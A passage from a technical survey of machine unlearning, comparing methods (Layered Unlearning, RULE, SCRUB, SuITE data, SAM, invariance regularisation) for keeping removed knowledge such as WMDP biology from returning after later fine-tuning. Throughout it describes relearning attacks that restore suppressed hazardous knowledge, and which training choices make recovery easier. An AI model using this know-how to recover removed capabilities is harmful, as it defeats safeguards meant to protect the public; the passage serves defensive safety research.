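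Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set lowered the score to 2%, but fine-tuning raised it to 51% on unrelated data and 53% on the retain set. Singh and colleagues' own method, JensUn, trains the model to reply "No idea" under a loss with an upper limit. After 400 unlearning steps, either kind of fine-tuning raised its score only from 1% to 3%. Both methods used paraphrased questions, so the difference came from the rest of the training procedure. These figures do not measure how much the paraphrases contributed.

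A larger forget set can be less varied. In *From Domains to Instances* (2026), the official biology set of 24,453 text chunks scored 0.14 for diversity, while a synthetic set of 9,196 chunks scored 0.36. On TOFU, synthetic questions increased diversity by 26% for the smallest forget set but by only 7% for the largest. These scores do not measure recovery.

Developers who control the original fine-tuning can prepare for deletion at that stage. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that facts were easier to unlearn when the model had learned each one from several paraphrases rather than a single description. This does not help with facts the model had already learned in pretraining.

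### Layered Unlearning

Paraphrasing varies how the forget set describes each fact, but training can still suppress all the facts in the same way. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives an example of easily reversed suppression in a simple artificial network, where resetting one bias (a constant added to a unit's input) partly exposed a feature that training had hidden. The paper does not claim that language models behave the same way.

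With Layered Unlearning, their staged method, Qian and colleagues try to create several suppression mechanisms, which they call inhibitors. The method splits the forget set at random into k parts, called folds, and runs k stages with any existing unlearning method U:

θᵢ = U(θᵢ₋₁, forget F₁ to Fᵢ, retain R and Fᵢ₊₁ to Fₖ)

Here θᵢ denotes the weights after stage i, F₁ to Fₖ are the folds, and R is the ordinary retain set. The schedule for three folds, A, B and C, is as follows.

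| Stage | Folds to forget | Data to retain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and R |
| 2 | A and B | C and R |
| 3 | A, B and C | R |

In stage 1 the model has to suppress fold A while still answering questions about B and C, so the inhibitor it learns must depend on something specific to A. Stage 2 can add an inhibitor that covers A and B, and stage 3 can add one that covers all three folds. Fine-tuning on B should remove the inhibitors from stages 2 and 3. That restores C, but the inhibitor from stage 1 still suppresses A. Fine-tuning on A removes all three inhibitors, so B and C return as well.

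A toy classifier of points in a plane behaved as this account predicts. After ordinary unlearning of two folds, A and B, relearning B restored accuracy on A to 93%. After Layered Unlearning, relearning B restored it to only 30%. The protection worked in only one direction, since relearning A restored accuracy on B to 93% after ordinary unlearning and 96% after Layered Unlearning.

For language models, Qian and colleagues used Zephyr-7B with the WMDP data set, MMLU subjects and the event years from Deeb and Roger's work. The table gives accuracy on one fold of WMDP after unlearning with RMU and then fine-tuning on another fold. Guessing would give 25%.

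| Fine-tuned on → scored on | RMU, after multiple-choice questions | Layered RMU, after multiple-choice questions | RMU, after plain text | Layered RMU, after plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| C → A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| C → B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| A → B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A → C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| B → C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |

Layering protected A from fine-tuning on B or C, especially when the fine-tuning used multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on the general retain set was 57% with or without layering. Steering each fold towards its own random vector without separate stages did not protect A in the same way, which suggests that the protection came from the stages.

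The results on the event years were stronger. After fine-tuning on plain text from both B and C, accuracy on A was 59% with ordinary RMU but only 32% with layered RMU, close to the 29% measured before fine-tuning. Layering also helped SimNPO, a variant of NPO, whichever fold was used for fine-tuning. On WMDP, multiple-choice fine-tuning on any one fold brought accuracy on the other folds to 47–54% with ordinary SimNPO and 40–45% with layered SimNPO.

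Layered RMU failed in several cases. It gave C no protection, and fine-tuning on A or B restored more of C than after ordinary RMU. Fine-tuning on plain text removed much of the benefit on WMDP. With four folds, fine-tuning on plain text from the second fold brought the first fold back to 51%, compared with 47% after ordinary RMU, so layering slightly increased recovery.

Immediately after layered RMU, accuracy on A was 15%, about 3.6 standard errors below guessing for a fold of 245 questions. A model without the relevant information would rarely score so low, unless it tended to choose an answer letter that was seldom correct. The model may have been avoiding the right answers, which would require it still to encode something about them.

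Qian and colleagues used only one learning rate for their recovery attempts. That was enough to break ordinary RMU and SimNPO, but a wider search like Deeb and Roger's could recover more from the layered models. They suggest that layering might help against fine-tuning on unrelated data, but did not test this. The method also needs careful tuning at every stage and more computation than a single unlearning run. With k folds, the model must tell apart k(k − 1)/2 pairs of folds, which limits how many folds are practical.

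Because the protection is one-way, the order of the folds matters, and a developer could put the most harmful material in the first fold and the material outsiders are most likely to have in the last. In the toy classifier, recovery was also weaker when the folds covered clearly separate clusters of points. Dividing a language model's forget set by subject might have a similar effect, but the language-model experiments divided it at random.

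### What to change when renewing a forget set

The findings above suggest three changes to make to a forget set before a refresh: new paraphrases, newly discovered examples and new folds.

New paraphrases are the easiest to add. Before each refresh, the developer can find sentence structures that the forget set shares with the latest fine-tuning data, and add versions of the forgotten questions that use other structures. Keeping some of the original questions would guard against a return of the old phrasing. The developer should test with paraphrases held out of training, because Singh and colleagues found that asking each question in many ways raised the measured accuracy of unlearned models by as much as 43%.

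*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RULE, a method that adds examples generated by the model itself to the forget set in every round of unlearning. RULE samples many answers to each forget-set question, scores them against the true answer, adds those that score above a threshold to the forget set and unlearns again. It builds up the retain set through similar sampling and filtering.

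After gradient ascent with ordinary retain-set training on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, at least one of 128 sampled answers revealed the forgotten fact for 84% of TOFU questions. Adding RULE to the same method reduced this to 4%. The improvement was smaller on news articles. With 16 samples, the highest overlap with the true answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.77 after NPO and 0.50 after NPO with RULE.

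The retrained reference model on TOFU revealed the answer to 62% of questions, probably in part because many TOFU questions need only a yes or no. RULE, at 4%, therefore suppresses answers more than true forgetting would, as BLADE does. The 4% figure also measures leakage under repeated sampling immediately after unlearning, not recovery after further training.

*Beyond Visual Evidence* (2026) uses a similar loop for models that read document images. Each round, it probes the current model for pairs of sensitive fields that the model reveals without enough visual evidence, and uses those pairs as that round's forget set. The developer therefore doesn't have to predict every leak in advance. The same kind of probing could be used after fine-tuning to find which forgotten answers have come back. Because probing finds only the leaks that its prompts bring out, the original examples should stay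 in the forget set.

New folds suit deletion requests that arrive over time. A developer who has unlearned A, B and C in layers and then receives a new batch, D, could add a fourth stage that forgets all four while keeping the ordinary retain set. If the pattern from layered RMU holds, fine-tuning on D would restore less of the older folds, but D would have the weakest protection. The result could also differ from planning four folds from the start, because the earlier stages would not have trained the model to retain D. To give D the strongest protection, the developer would have to go back to the pre-unlearning weights and rerun the stages with D first. Both options require keeping the old forget data, which may conflict with a request to erase it.

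No published experiment appears to have compared a forget set renewed on a schedule with a fixed one over repeated rounds of later fine-tuning. The benefit of renewal is therefore inferred from single-round relearning tests and from methods that update the forget set during unlearning. A direct test would start with two identical unlearned models, give both the same later training and the same number of repeated unlearning steps, and renew the forget set for only one. Scoring both on facts and phrasings absent from all the training would show whether the new examples helped more than the extra unlearning steps alone.

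## Interleaving retention data with forgetting

During unlearning, developers can alternate forgetting steps with training steps on retention data, which repair damage to other knowledge as it occurs. They can also mix retention data into the training data for later fine-tuning, so that the model doesn't lose older abilities as it learns a new task.

Both uses protect general ability, but neither directly protects forgetting. When a model loses an ability that the retention data cover, its errors on those data increase and further training corrects them. But the retention data contain no forget-set questions, so forgotten knowledge can return without increasing those errors, and the training then does nothing to remove it. To penalise recovery, a developer has to add forgetting steps to the later training, which turns that training into a refresh.

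### Alternating steps in SCRUB and NegGrad+

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, introduced SCRUB for image classifiers. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, and trains a second copy, called the student, with the loss

loss = α × (divergence from teacher on retain set) + γ × (prediction loss on retain set) − (divergence from teacher on forget set)

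The divergence measures how much the student's predicted probabilities differ from the teacher's, and α and γ are constants. Minimising this loss keeps the student close to the teacher on the retain set and moves it away from the teacher on the forget set.

When Kurmanji and colleagues minimised all three terms together, the loss oscillated, which they attribute to interference between the two goals. SCRUB therefore alternates a full pass over the forget set with a full pass over the retain set. The forgetting passes stop after a fixed number of rounds, and retain passes can continue to repair any remaining damage. Their experiments used two to ten forgetting passes, and half of the twelve settings added one to five retain passes at the end. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) ran SCRUB for 1,000 steps but used forgetting steps only in the first 200.

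In one experiment, Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels of 50 training images from each of two classes and used these 100 images as the forget set. The original classifier misclassified 56% of new images from those classes. SCRUB reduced this to 19%, compared with 24% for a retrained reference model, and made no errors on the retained images of those classes. Alternating between forgetting steps and training on retained data can therefore combine forgetting with good general performance, but this experiment did not test whether the forgetting survived further training.

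NegGrad+, which the same paper uses for comparison, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = β × (retain-set prediction loss) − (1 − β) × (forget-set prediction loss)

*Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) points out that NegGrad+ becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set at β = 1 and pure gradient ascent at β = 0. Kurmanji and colleagues set β to 0.95 in small experiments and 0.9999 in larger ones, because small values soon made training diverge. On the mislabelled images, NegGrad+ reduced the error only to 47.5%.

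The joint version computes both terms at every step. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) alternated them in *From Dormant to Deleted* because this gave higher test accuracy and lower forget-set accuracy. They give no figures for the comparison and do not say whether the advantage survived later fine-tuning.

### How a retain step can restore forgotten knowledge

Let L_F be the model's ordinary prediction loss on the forget set. It falls as the model recalls more of the forgotten material, so unlearning tries to raise it. Let g_F be the gradient of L_F and g_R the gradient of the retain loss. A retain step of size η changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_R. To first order, its effect on L_F is

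L_F(θ − ηg_R) ≈ L_F(θ) − η(g_F · g_R)

If the dot product g_F · g_R is positive, a retain step lowers L_F and moves the model towards recovery. If it is negative, the step strengthens the forgetting, and if it is zero, the step has no first-order effect on L_F.

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_F = (1, 0), g_R = (0.3, 1) and η = 0.1. The dot product is 0.3, so each retain step lowers L_F by 0.03. A forgetting step moves the weights by +ηg_F and raises L_F by 0.1, so each alternating pair of steps raises L_F by 0.07. Once the forgetting steps stop, ten more retain steps would lower L_F by 0.3 if the gradients stayed the same, cancelling three forgetting steps.

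In practice, the gradients change as the weights move, and the retain gradient shrinks as the model fits the retain set. The calculation therefore gives the direction of the first few steps but cannot predict how far recovery will go. It does show a risk in ending an unlearning run with retain steps alone, because those steps repair general ability but also fine-tune the model on retain data, which can restore forgotten material.

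### Recovery from retain data in image classifiers

Siddiqui and colleagues measured this risk on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and chose 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures as the forget set. After 100 passes of unlearning, they fine-tuned the model for ten passes on the retain set, either alone or with 10 or 100 forget-set images added. They then measured accuracy on the forget-set images not used in fine-tuning. Because the model was small, they could also produce a retrained reference and fine-tune it the same way.

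The result depended on which airplanes Siddiqui and colleagues chose for the forget set. A classifier trained on the other airplanes still recognises typical ones, so the reference model scored almost perfectly on a typical forget set. A random selection gave nearly the same result because most images are typical. Neither set can be used to distinguish recovered memory from ordinary generalisation, so they concentrated on atypical airplanes, which a model tends to classify correctly only if it has trained on them.

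Several methods lowered accuracy on atypical images to around 50%, close to that of the retrained reference. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100% for SCRUB, random relabelling (which gives each forget-set image a new random label at every step) and Circuit Breakers (which changes the model's internal representations of the forget set). The reference stayed at about 50%, so the recovery must have come from information that unlearning had left in the weights.

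The same thing happened when the 500 atypical images came from all ten classes. On Imagenette, a dataset of higher-resolution images, SCRUB's forget-set accuracy rose from 86% to 93% after fine-tuning on the retain set, while the reference's fell from 68% to 64%. SCRUB had already forgotten less than the reference before fine-tuning, so the rise is only part of its failure.

A common privacy test, the membership inference attack, did not detect the problem. In this attack, a tester tries to tell from a model's outputs which examples were in its training data. The attack was right 51.6% of the time on the SCRUB model and 52.2% on the reference, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. Siddiqui and colleagues used a simple version of the attack, and a stronger one might have found the remaining information.

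Siddiqui and colleagues also replaced the retain set with test images that the model had never seen. Recovery was somewhat weaker, especially when the fine-tuning included few or no forget-set images. They relate the stronger recovery with the original training images to an earlier finding that models trained repeatedly on documents in a fixed order began to recover a document before it came round again. Developers who want to preserve general ability might therefore do better to use new retention examples than to replay the original training data, although the evidence comes only from image classifiers.

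A model can also be trained on retain data while it forgets. One method in the comparison used only the retain set and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. After 100 passes, accuracy on the atypical airplanes was 42%. Ten more passes on the retain set without weight decay raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning without any such regulariser failed to unlearn the images, so the retain data did not cause the forgetting. Siddiqui and colleagues then developed methods that move the weights further from their original values, and these resisted recovery better.

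### What the retain set should contain

For language models, the retain set also determines how narrowly the model forgets. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built SUITE, a set of training and test questions that marks this boundary closely. One of its four topics is the 1986 Challenger disaster, with 25 facts to forget. The retain set for this topic includes

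- facts at increasing distances from the disaster, beginning with other facts about the Challenger shuttle
- questions with the same form as a forget-set question, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres
- questions that use the same words in another sense, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific
- unrelated general knowledge.

They compared SUITE with a narrower data set modelled on the one Singh and colleagues used. The narrower data set's retain set covered only related topics, such as other space missions, and its forget set contained only direct questions about the disaster. SUITE's forget set also has reverse questions, which give the fact and ask for the event.

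The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A fact counts as known if the model reveals it in response to any version of any test question, including indirect questions that do not name the disaster. Each of the 25 facts is worth four percentage points. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem.

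| Method | Facts still known, narrow data | Retain accuracy, narrow data | Facts still known, SUITE | Retain accuracy, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 23.8% | 4% | 45.2% |
| JensUn | 12% | 45.7% | 0% | 49.1% |
| NPO | 96% | 40.8% | 12% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 39.5% | 36% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 46.9% | 100% | 49.8% |

Better data reduced the number of known facts for every method except RMU. It also raised retain accuracy for every method except NPO, nearly doubling it for GradDiff. Both the forget set and the retain set changed, so these gains don't show how much the retention data contributed.

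Peleg and colleagues isolated part of that contribution with JensUn++, their extension of JensUn, which trains the model to give a fluent refusal. Leaving the questions of the same form out of the retain set lowered retain accuracy from 50.5% to 48.5%. Leaving out either the general-knowledge questions or the questions with shared words lowered it by one point or less. Forgetting was complete in every case. These results support using a varied retain set to protect general ability, but Peleg and colleagues did not report relearning results for these variants, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety makes forgetting more durable.

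The narrow retain set also led some models to suppress a word rather than a topic. The RMU model trained with it produced gibberish for all ten harmless test questions that contained "Challenger". When the same questions used lowercase "challenger", the model gave plausible answers, though many were wrong. The retain set had no examples of the capitalised word in other contexts to discourage this shortcut.

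The arrangement of the data mattered too. Peleg and colleagues paired each retain question with a forget question of the same format, where possible the one whose form it copied. Without this pairing, the share of facts left after unlearning rose from 4% to 40% for GradDiff, from 12% to 28% for NPO and from 36% to 72% for PDU. JensUn++ still removed every fact, but its retain accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Pairing probably helps because the two questions differ mainly in content, so the model cannot separate them by format. These results concern how the data is combined during unlearning, and were measured before any later fine-tuning.

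### Relearning from the retain set in language models

Peleg and colleagues also fine-tuned unlearned models on the exact retain set used for unlearning. They had removed all four SUITE topics together. For fine-tuning, they chose a learning rate at least as high as any used for unlearning and trained until accuracy on the retain questions exceeded 90%. The models then revealed the following shares of the forgotten facts.

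| Model | JensUn++ | JensUn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11% | 18% |
| Ministral-3-3B-Instruct | 23% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 20% |

Before this fine-tuning, the share for JensUn++ was between 0% and 10%. So there was some recovery, though limited, from data that the same models had trained on throughout unlearning. The paper has no retrained reference model, so some of the rise could reflect better guessing from related facts.

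The balance between forgetting and retention during unlearning may affect this recovery. At the start of a run, the model still matches its original behaviour on the retain set, so the retain gradient is small and the forget gradient dominates. Later, the retain gradient dominates. JensUn++ rescales the forget loss at each step to keep the two gradients similar in size. This addresses the same conflict as SCRUB's alternating passes, but within a joint loss.

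JensUn++ could make the model forget every fact about the Challenger disaster with or without this rescaling. Relearning then brought back 16% of the facts when unlearning had used rescaling and 44% when it had not. But unlearning without rescaling needed a learning rate about thirteen times higher, so the difference may come partly from the learning rate.

Another experiment removed the four topics one after another, so the removal of each topic except the last had to survive further training on other forget and retain questions. With JensUn++ on the Llama model, none of the facts from the first three topics had returned by the end. This is encouraging, but the later stages kept training the model to refuse questions with the same sentence, which could have reinforced the earlier refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning on a customer's data would not normally include this refusal training.

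### Avoiding damage instead of repairing it

Some researchers argue that unlearning should avoid damaging other knowledge in the first place. A trained model's weights result from a vast amount of optimisation, and a short run of retain steps may not repair all the damage done by careless forgetting steps. They also argue that unselective forgetting is easier to undo.

A model can make "Paris" less likely in "The capital of France is Paris" by losing the fact, but also by losing the meaning of "capital" or the tendency to put a noun after "is". In one experiment, unlearning this sentence also made the model unlearn that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. If unlearning hazardous biology similarly weakens ordinary biological concepts, fine-tuning on harmless biology could rebuild those concepts and bring back the hazardous knowledge too.

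Disruption Masking compares, for each weight, the gradient u of the loss that unlearning minimises with the gradient r of the retain loss. It updates only the weights for which u and r have the same sign. A forgetting step with learning rate η changes the retain loss by about −η times the sum of the products u × r. The mask makes every product in the sum positive, so to first order the step lowers the retain loss while it removes the target knowledge. A retain step taken immediately afterwards would also tend to push those weights further in the same direction instead of back.

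In the two-weight example, the forgetting step would raise the first weight and leave the second unchanged. The retain step lowers the first weight, so the signs conflict and the mask blocks the whole forgetting step. A large model has many more weights on which the gradients can agree, but if a fact depends mainly on weights that other knowledge also depends on, masking could leave much of that fact in place.

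The proponents' evidence comes from hundreds of small experiments. They report that a method combining masking with other techniques outperformed TAR, a leading method for resisting fine-tuning, by 40%. That figure is for the whole combination, so it does not measure the effect of masking alone.

A critic questioned one of the proponents' comparisons because the conventional method had raised the retain loss so much that the model would have been useless. The critic argued that better settings should have kept the rise small. The proponents replied that slower forgetting would have let the retain steps keep up better, though not perfectly, but would have made the run much longer. They suggested restating the result as using less compute to reach the same amount of forgetting and damage.

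The critic also suspected that the recovery attempts had stopped too early, and expected random noise in the weights to protect better against unknown attacks. The proponents promised recovery curves and described a newer version that used no retain steps and reduced WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28% with very little rise in retain loss. But when they tried the approach on a tendency to make threats, fine-tuning on threats brought the behaviour back only somewhat more slowly. The evidence therefore supports the approach more as a way to limit damage than as a way to prevent recovery.

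### Mixing retention data into later fine-tuning

None of these experiments shows that interleaving retention data preserves forgetting in a language model. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, forgotten names returned despite SCRUB's alternating steps, and Singh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the retain set restored much of what GradDiff had removed. Layered Unlearning also trains on data to retain and data to forget in a planned order, but its protection comes from changing which data belong to each group. A test of whether mixing helps would fine-tune the same unlearned model on a new task with and without added retention data, using the same number of new-task steps, and compare the forgotten facts that return.

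The first-order calculation gives a condition under which mixing could help. Let g_N be the gradient for the new task, and suppose that retention data make up a share m of each batch. A training step then changes L_F by about

−η[(1 − m)(g_F · g_N) + m(g_F · g_R)]

For a fixed batch size, adding retention data slows recovery only if g_F · g_R is smaller than g_F · g_N. If g_F · g_N is 0.5 and g_F · g_R is 0.3, an equal mixture of new-task and retention data gives a dot product of 0.4, so L_F falls more slowly than with the new task alone. If g_F · g_N is only 0.1, the same mixture gives 0.2 and doubles the initial rate of recovery. Mixing could therefore weaken the forgetting when the new task is unrelated to the forgotten material but the retention data are closely related to it.

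Peleg and colleagues found that retain questions with the same form as the forget set protected general ability the most during unlearning. But in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, such questions had gradients close to those of the forgotten questions and restored the most names when used in later training. Forgetting steps counteract this effect during unlearning, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include them.

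A developer that still has the forget set could estimate the dot products before fine-tuning and leave out retention examples that align strongly with it. This would exclude some of the examples most useful for keeping neighbouring knowledge intact, and the estimates would become outdated as the weights changed. The developer could instead constrain each update during later training, which would allow the estimates to be recalculated as training proceeds.

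## Regularisers that prepare a model for later weight changes

When other people will fine-tune a model, the protection has to be in the weights beforehand, so several groups have added an approximation of the later fine-tuning to the unlearning objective. Sharpness-aware minimisation approximates it with the most damaging small weight change, invariance regularisation with an ordinary fine-tuning dataset, and meta-learning with simulated fine-tuning runs during unlearning. Gradient Sealing, a method from September 2026, is designed to block the gradients through which fine-tuning would teach a capability.

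### Minimising the worst nearby loss

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) began as a way to make models generalise better to new data. Ordinary training lowers the loss at a single setting of the weights, while SAM lowers the highest loss within a small distance of that setting. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied this idea to unlearning. Their method minimises

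(largest value of U(θ + δ) for any δ no longer than ρ) + λ × R(θ)

Here θ denotes the weights, R is the retain loss, and U is the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten. The weight change δ represents relearning, and the radius ρ limits its length. A low value means the model stays unlearned even after the small change that restores the most forgotten knowledge.

Finding that change exactly would require a separate optimisation at every step, so SAM uses a first-order approximation. If g is the gradient of U at θ, then

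U(θ + δ) ≈ U(θ) + g · δ

For a given length, the dot product is largest when δ points in the same direction as g. The worst change is therefore δ* = ρg/‖g‖, and substituting it gives

U(θ + δ*) ≈ U(θ) + ρ‖g‖

SAM thus penalises the steepness of the forget loss as well as its height. Minimising the second term exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive to calculate for a large model. The practical algorithm leaves them out and repeats these steps:

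1. Calculate g on a batch from the forget set.
2. Shift the weights temporarily by ρg/‖g‖.
3. Calculate the forget gradient again at the shifted weights.
4. Return to the unshifted weights and calculate the retain gradient there.
5. Update the unshifted weights using the gradient from step 3 plus λ times the retain gradient.

Each update takes three gradient calculations instead of two.

A model with one weight, x, shows why flatness helps. Suppose the forget loss rises from its minimum at x = 0 as ½cx², where c is the curvature. If c is 100, a drift of 0.1 adds ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 to the loss. If c is 4, the same drift adds only 0.02. With ρ = 0.1, SAM would favour the flatter minimum even though both are equally deep. But a drift of 1 adds 2 to the loss even at the flatter minimum, so flatness delays recovery, but enough fine-tuning can still undo the forgetting.

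In the language-model experiments, Fan and colleagues set the radius ρ to only 0.01, measured across all the weights together. An optimiser step that changed each of seven billion weights by 0.00001 would move the model by 0.00001 × √7,000,000,000, or about 0.84, which is more than 80 times that radius. Any protection against realistic fine-tuning must therefore come from flatness that extends well beyond the region SAM optimises.

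### SAM in language models

Fan and colleagues tested SAM on Zephyr-7B-beta, using the WMDP biology texts as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set. They added SAM to NPO, GradDiff and RMU, then fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 to 60 examples from the forget set. The last column of the table gives MMLU accuracy before relearning, where higher is better. The other columns give accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where lower is better.

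| Method | After unlearning | 20 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes | 60 examples, one pass | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% | 42% |
| GradDiff | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% | 43% |
| GradDiff with SAM | 28% | 35% | 47% | 56% | 46% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% | 57% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% | 57% |

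The original model scores about 64% on these questions. With NPO alone, one pass over 20 examples restored about 45% of the lost accuracy, and one pass over 60 restored 97%. Adding SAM slowed recovery considerably, reducing these figures to 11% and 76%, but 60 examples still restored most of the knowledge. Training on more varied examples also reversed more of the unlearning than repeating the same ones. With NPO and SAM, the model reached 41% accuracy after three passes over 20 examples and 55% after one pass over 60, which is the same amount of training.

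SAM itself reduced general ability only slightly, although NPO and GradDiff had already lowered MMLU accuracy from about 58% to the mid-40s. SAM gave RMU much less protection against relearning. RMU changes only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32, while relearning can change all of them. In a further experiment, shifting the weights of layers 1 to 7 during SAM's temporary step gave better protection than shifting only layers 5 to 7.

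Other ways of smoothing the forget loss also helped. One averages the loss over three random weight changes instead of using the worst change. With NPO, this kept accuracy to 35% after one pass over 20 examples, compared with 30% for SAM, but three passes raised it to 58%. Another averages the weights from several points in the unlearning run, which gave 31% after one pass and 57% after three. Both methods were almost as resistant as SAM after one pass but lost most of that advantage as relearning continued.

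Protection was weaker on MUSE, a benchmark for removing BBC news articles or Harry Potter books from models fine-tuned on them. One of its scores, from 0 to 100, measures how closely a model reproduces the wording of the text to be forgotten. On the news articles, the original model scored 58, and unlearning with NPO lowered the score to 0 with or without SAM. Relearning on forget-set text then raised it to 57 without SAM and 51 with it. On the books, the original model scored almost 100, and relearning brought the score back to 68 without SAM and 58 with it.

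The results also depended on the radius ρ. In the tests on books, a radius of 0.001 did not help, and word-for-word recall returned to 71. With a radius of 0.1, recall returned only to 53, but the model's score for knowledge it should have retained fell from 35 to 24.

Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned the WMDP models on news classification, arithmetic and film-review sentiment. Models trained using NPO with SAM recovered less unlearned knowledge than those trained using NPO alone each time, but each run made only one pass over 60 examples, far fewer than a customer would normally use for a task. The relearning figures are averages over five random draws of data. A search across learning rates, like Deeb and Roger's, would be a harder test.

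### Mixed results in image classifiers

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, found a smaller and less consistent benefit in a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They chose three forget sets of 3,000 images each, one for each level of memorisation by the model (high, medium and low). After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model for one pass over the whole forget set and measured the gain in its accuracy on those images in percentage points.

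The table gives the average gain for the three forget sets, with and without adaptive SAM, a variant that scales the temporary change to each weight by that weight's size.

| Method | Learning rate 0.002 | Learning rate 0.003 | Learning rate 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | 8.6 | 11.2 | 12.8 |
| NegGrad+ with adaptive SAM | 8.5 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Random relabelling | 7.1 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| Random relabelling with adaptive SAM | 6.2 | 7.4 | 8.4 |

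Adaptive SAM reduced relearning after random relabelling by about one point. It made almost no difference to NegGrad+, and at the highest learning rate relearning was slightly greater with Adaptive SAM (13.0 points) than without it (12.8). That setting is an exception to the consistent improvement Tang and Khanna describe.

These averages are difficult to interpret. Models unlearned with NegGrad+ still classified about 98% of the least memorised images correctly, so accuracy on that set could hardly rise. Models unlearned with SAM also often retained more of the forget set before fine-tuning, which left them less to recover. In the main experiments, accuracy on the set with medium memorisation was 60% after ordinary NegGrad+ and 70% after the stronger adaptive SAM setting. Because the test used the same images for fine-tuning and scoring, the gains also include new learning.

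Fan and colleagues use SAM to flatten only the forget loss, while Tang and Khanna apply it to the combined loss, which also flattens the retain loss. Tang and Khanna's analysis of a small two-layer network helps explain why this second version can leave more of the forget set intact. In that network, SAM learns more efficiently than ordinary training from retained examples, but it loses this advantage when fitting the reversed objective on the forget set.

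Using SAM in the original training seemed to increase recovery after unlearning. Across three unlearning methods, each tested with and without SAM at three learning rates, models originally trained with adaptive SAM regained more accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons. Developers therefore cannot assume that a flat original model will make durable unlearning easier.

Tang and Khanna also propose Sharp MinMax, which seeks a sharp minimum for the forget set. It maximises sharpness in the weights that matter most to the forget set, so that the forgetting fits the chosen images closely, and applies SAM to the remaining weights using the retain set. With adaptive SAM on the remaining weights, the gain from relearning was between 8.3 and 12.7 points across the three learning rates, about the same as for NegGrad+ with adaptive SAM. If flatness of the forget loss were the main source of protection, Sharp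 MinMax should have been much easier to reverse. The difference between image classifiers and language models could explain the result, as could splitting the weights into two groups.

SAM also takes longer to run when applied to the whole loss. Adaptive SAM roughly doubled the running time of NegGrad+. A faster variant, which takes the direction of the temporary change from the optimiser's record of recent gradients, added only about 14%, but Tang and Khanna did not include it in the relearning test.

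### Invariance to a fine-tuning dataset

SAM uses no information about the data that a customer might choose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, use a sample fine-tuning dataset instead. Their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adapts invariant risk minimisation, a technique for finding features on which one predictor works best across several training environments. ILU treats each fine-tuning dataset as an environment and adds a penalty to the usual unlearning loss:

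ILU loss = unlearning loss + λ × (slope of the loss on dataset D with respect to w, at w = 1)²

The number w multiplies the scores that the model gives to possible next words. A non-zero slope means that scaling all the scores up or down would improve the model's predictions on D. The penalty pushes the model towards a point where neither change would help. In each training step, the developer calculates the unlearning loss on the forget and retain sets and the slope on a batch from D, then updates the weights using both.

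For one word, the slope is the probability-weighted average score of all possible words minus the score of the correct word. Suppose there are two possible words, with scores of 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The weighted average score is 1.76, so the slope is −0.24 when the first word is correct and 1.76 when the second is. If the first word is correct 88% of the time, the slope averages zero.

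In this example, the penalty is zero when the model's confidence matches how often it is right. The model could still learn a lot from D through other weight changes, so a zero penalty does not mean that fine-tuning would leave the weights unchanged. The argument for ILU therefore depends mainly on its experimental results.

Wang and colleagues unlearned WMDP biology from Zephyr-7B-beta. For D they used GSM8K (school-level arithmetic problems), either alone or combined with news classification and a test of common-sense pronoun interpretation. They then fine-tuned the models on six tasks (these three plus film-review sentiment, inference between sentences and paraphrase detection) until accuracy on the new task stopped improving. The third column averages WMDP accuracy over the six tasks and three points in each run, including the end.

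| Method | WMDP accuracy before fine-tuning | WMDP accuracy during fine-tuning | MMLU before fine-tuning | Accuracy on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64% | 63% | 58% | 83% |
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 57% | 82% |
| RMU with ILU, arithmetic only | 32% | 35% | 58% | 82% |
| RMU with ILU, three datasets | 33% | 36% | 57% | 82% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 57% | 80% |
| NPO with ILU, arithmetic only | 44% | 44% | 56% | 81% |
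| NPO with ILU, three datasets | 47% | 48% | 52% | 81% |

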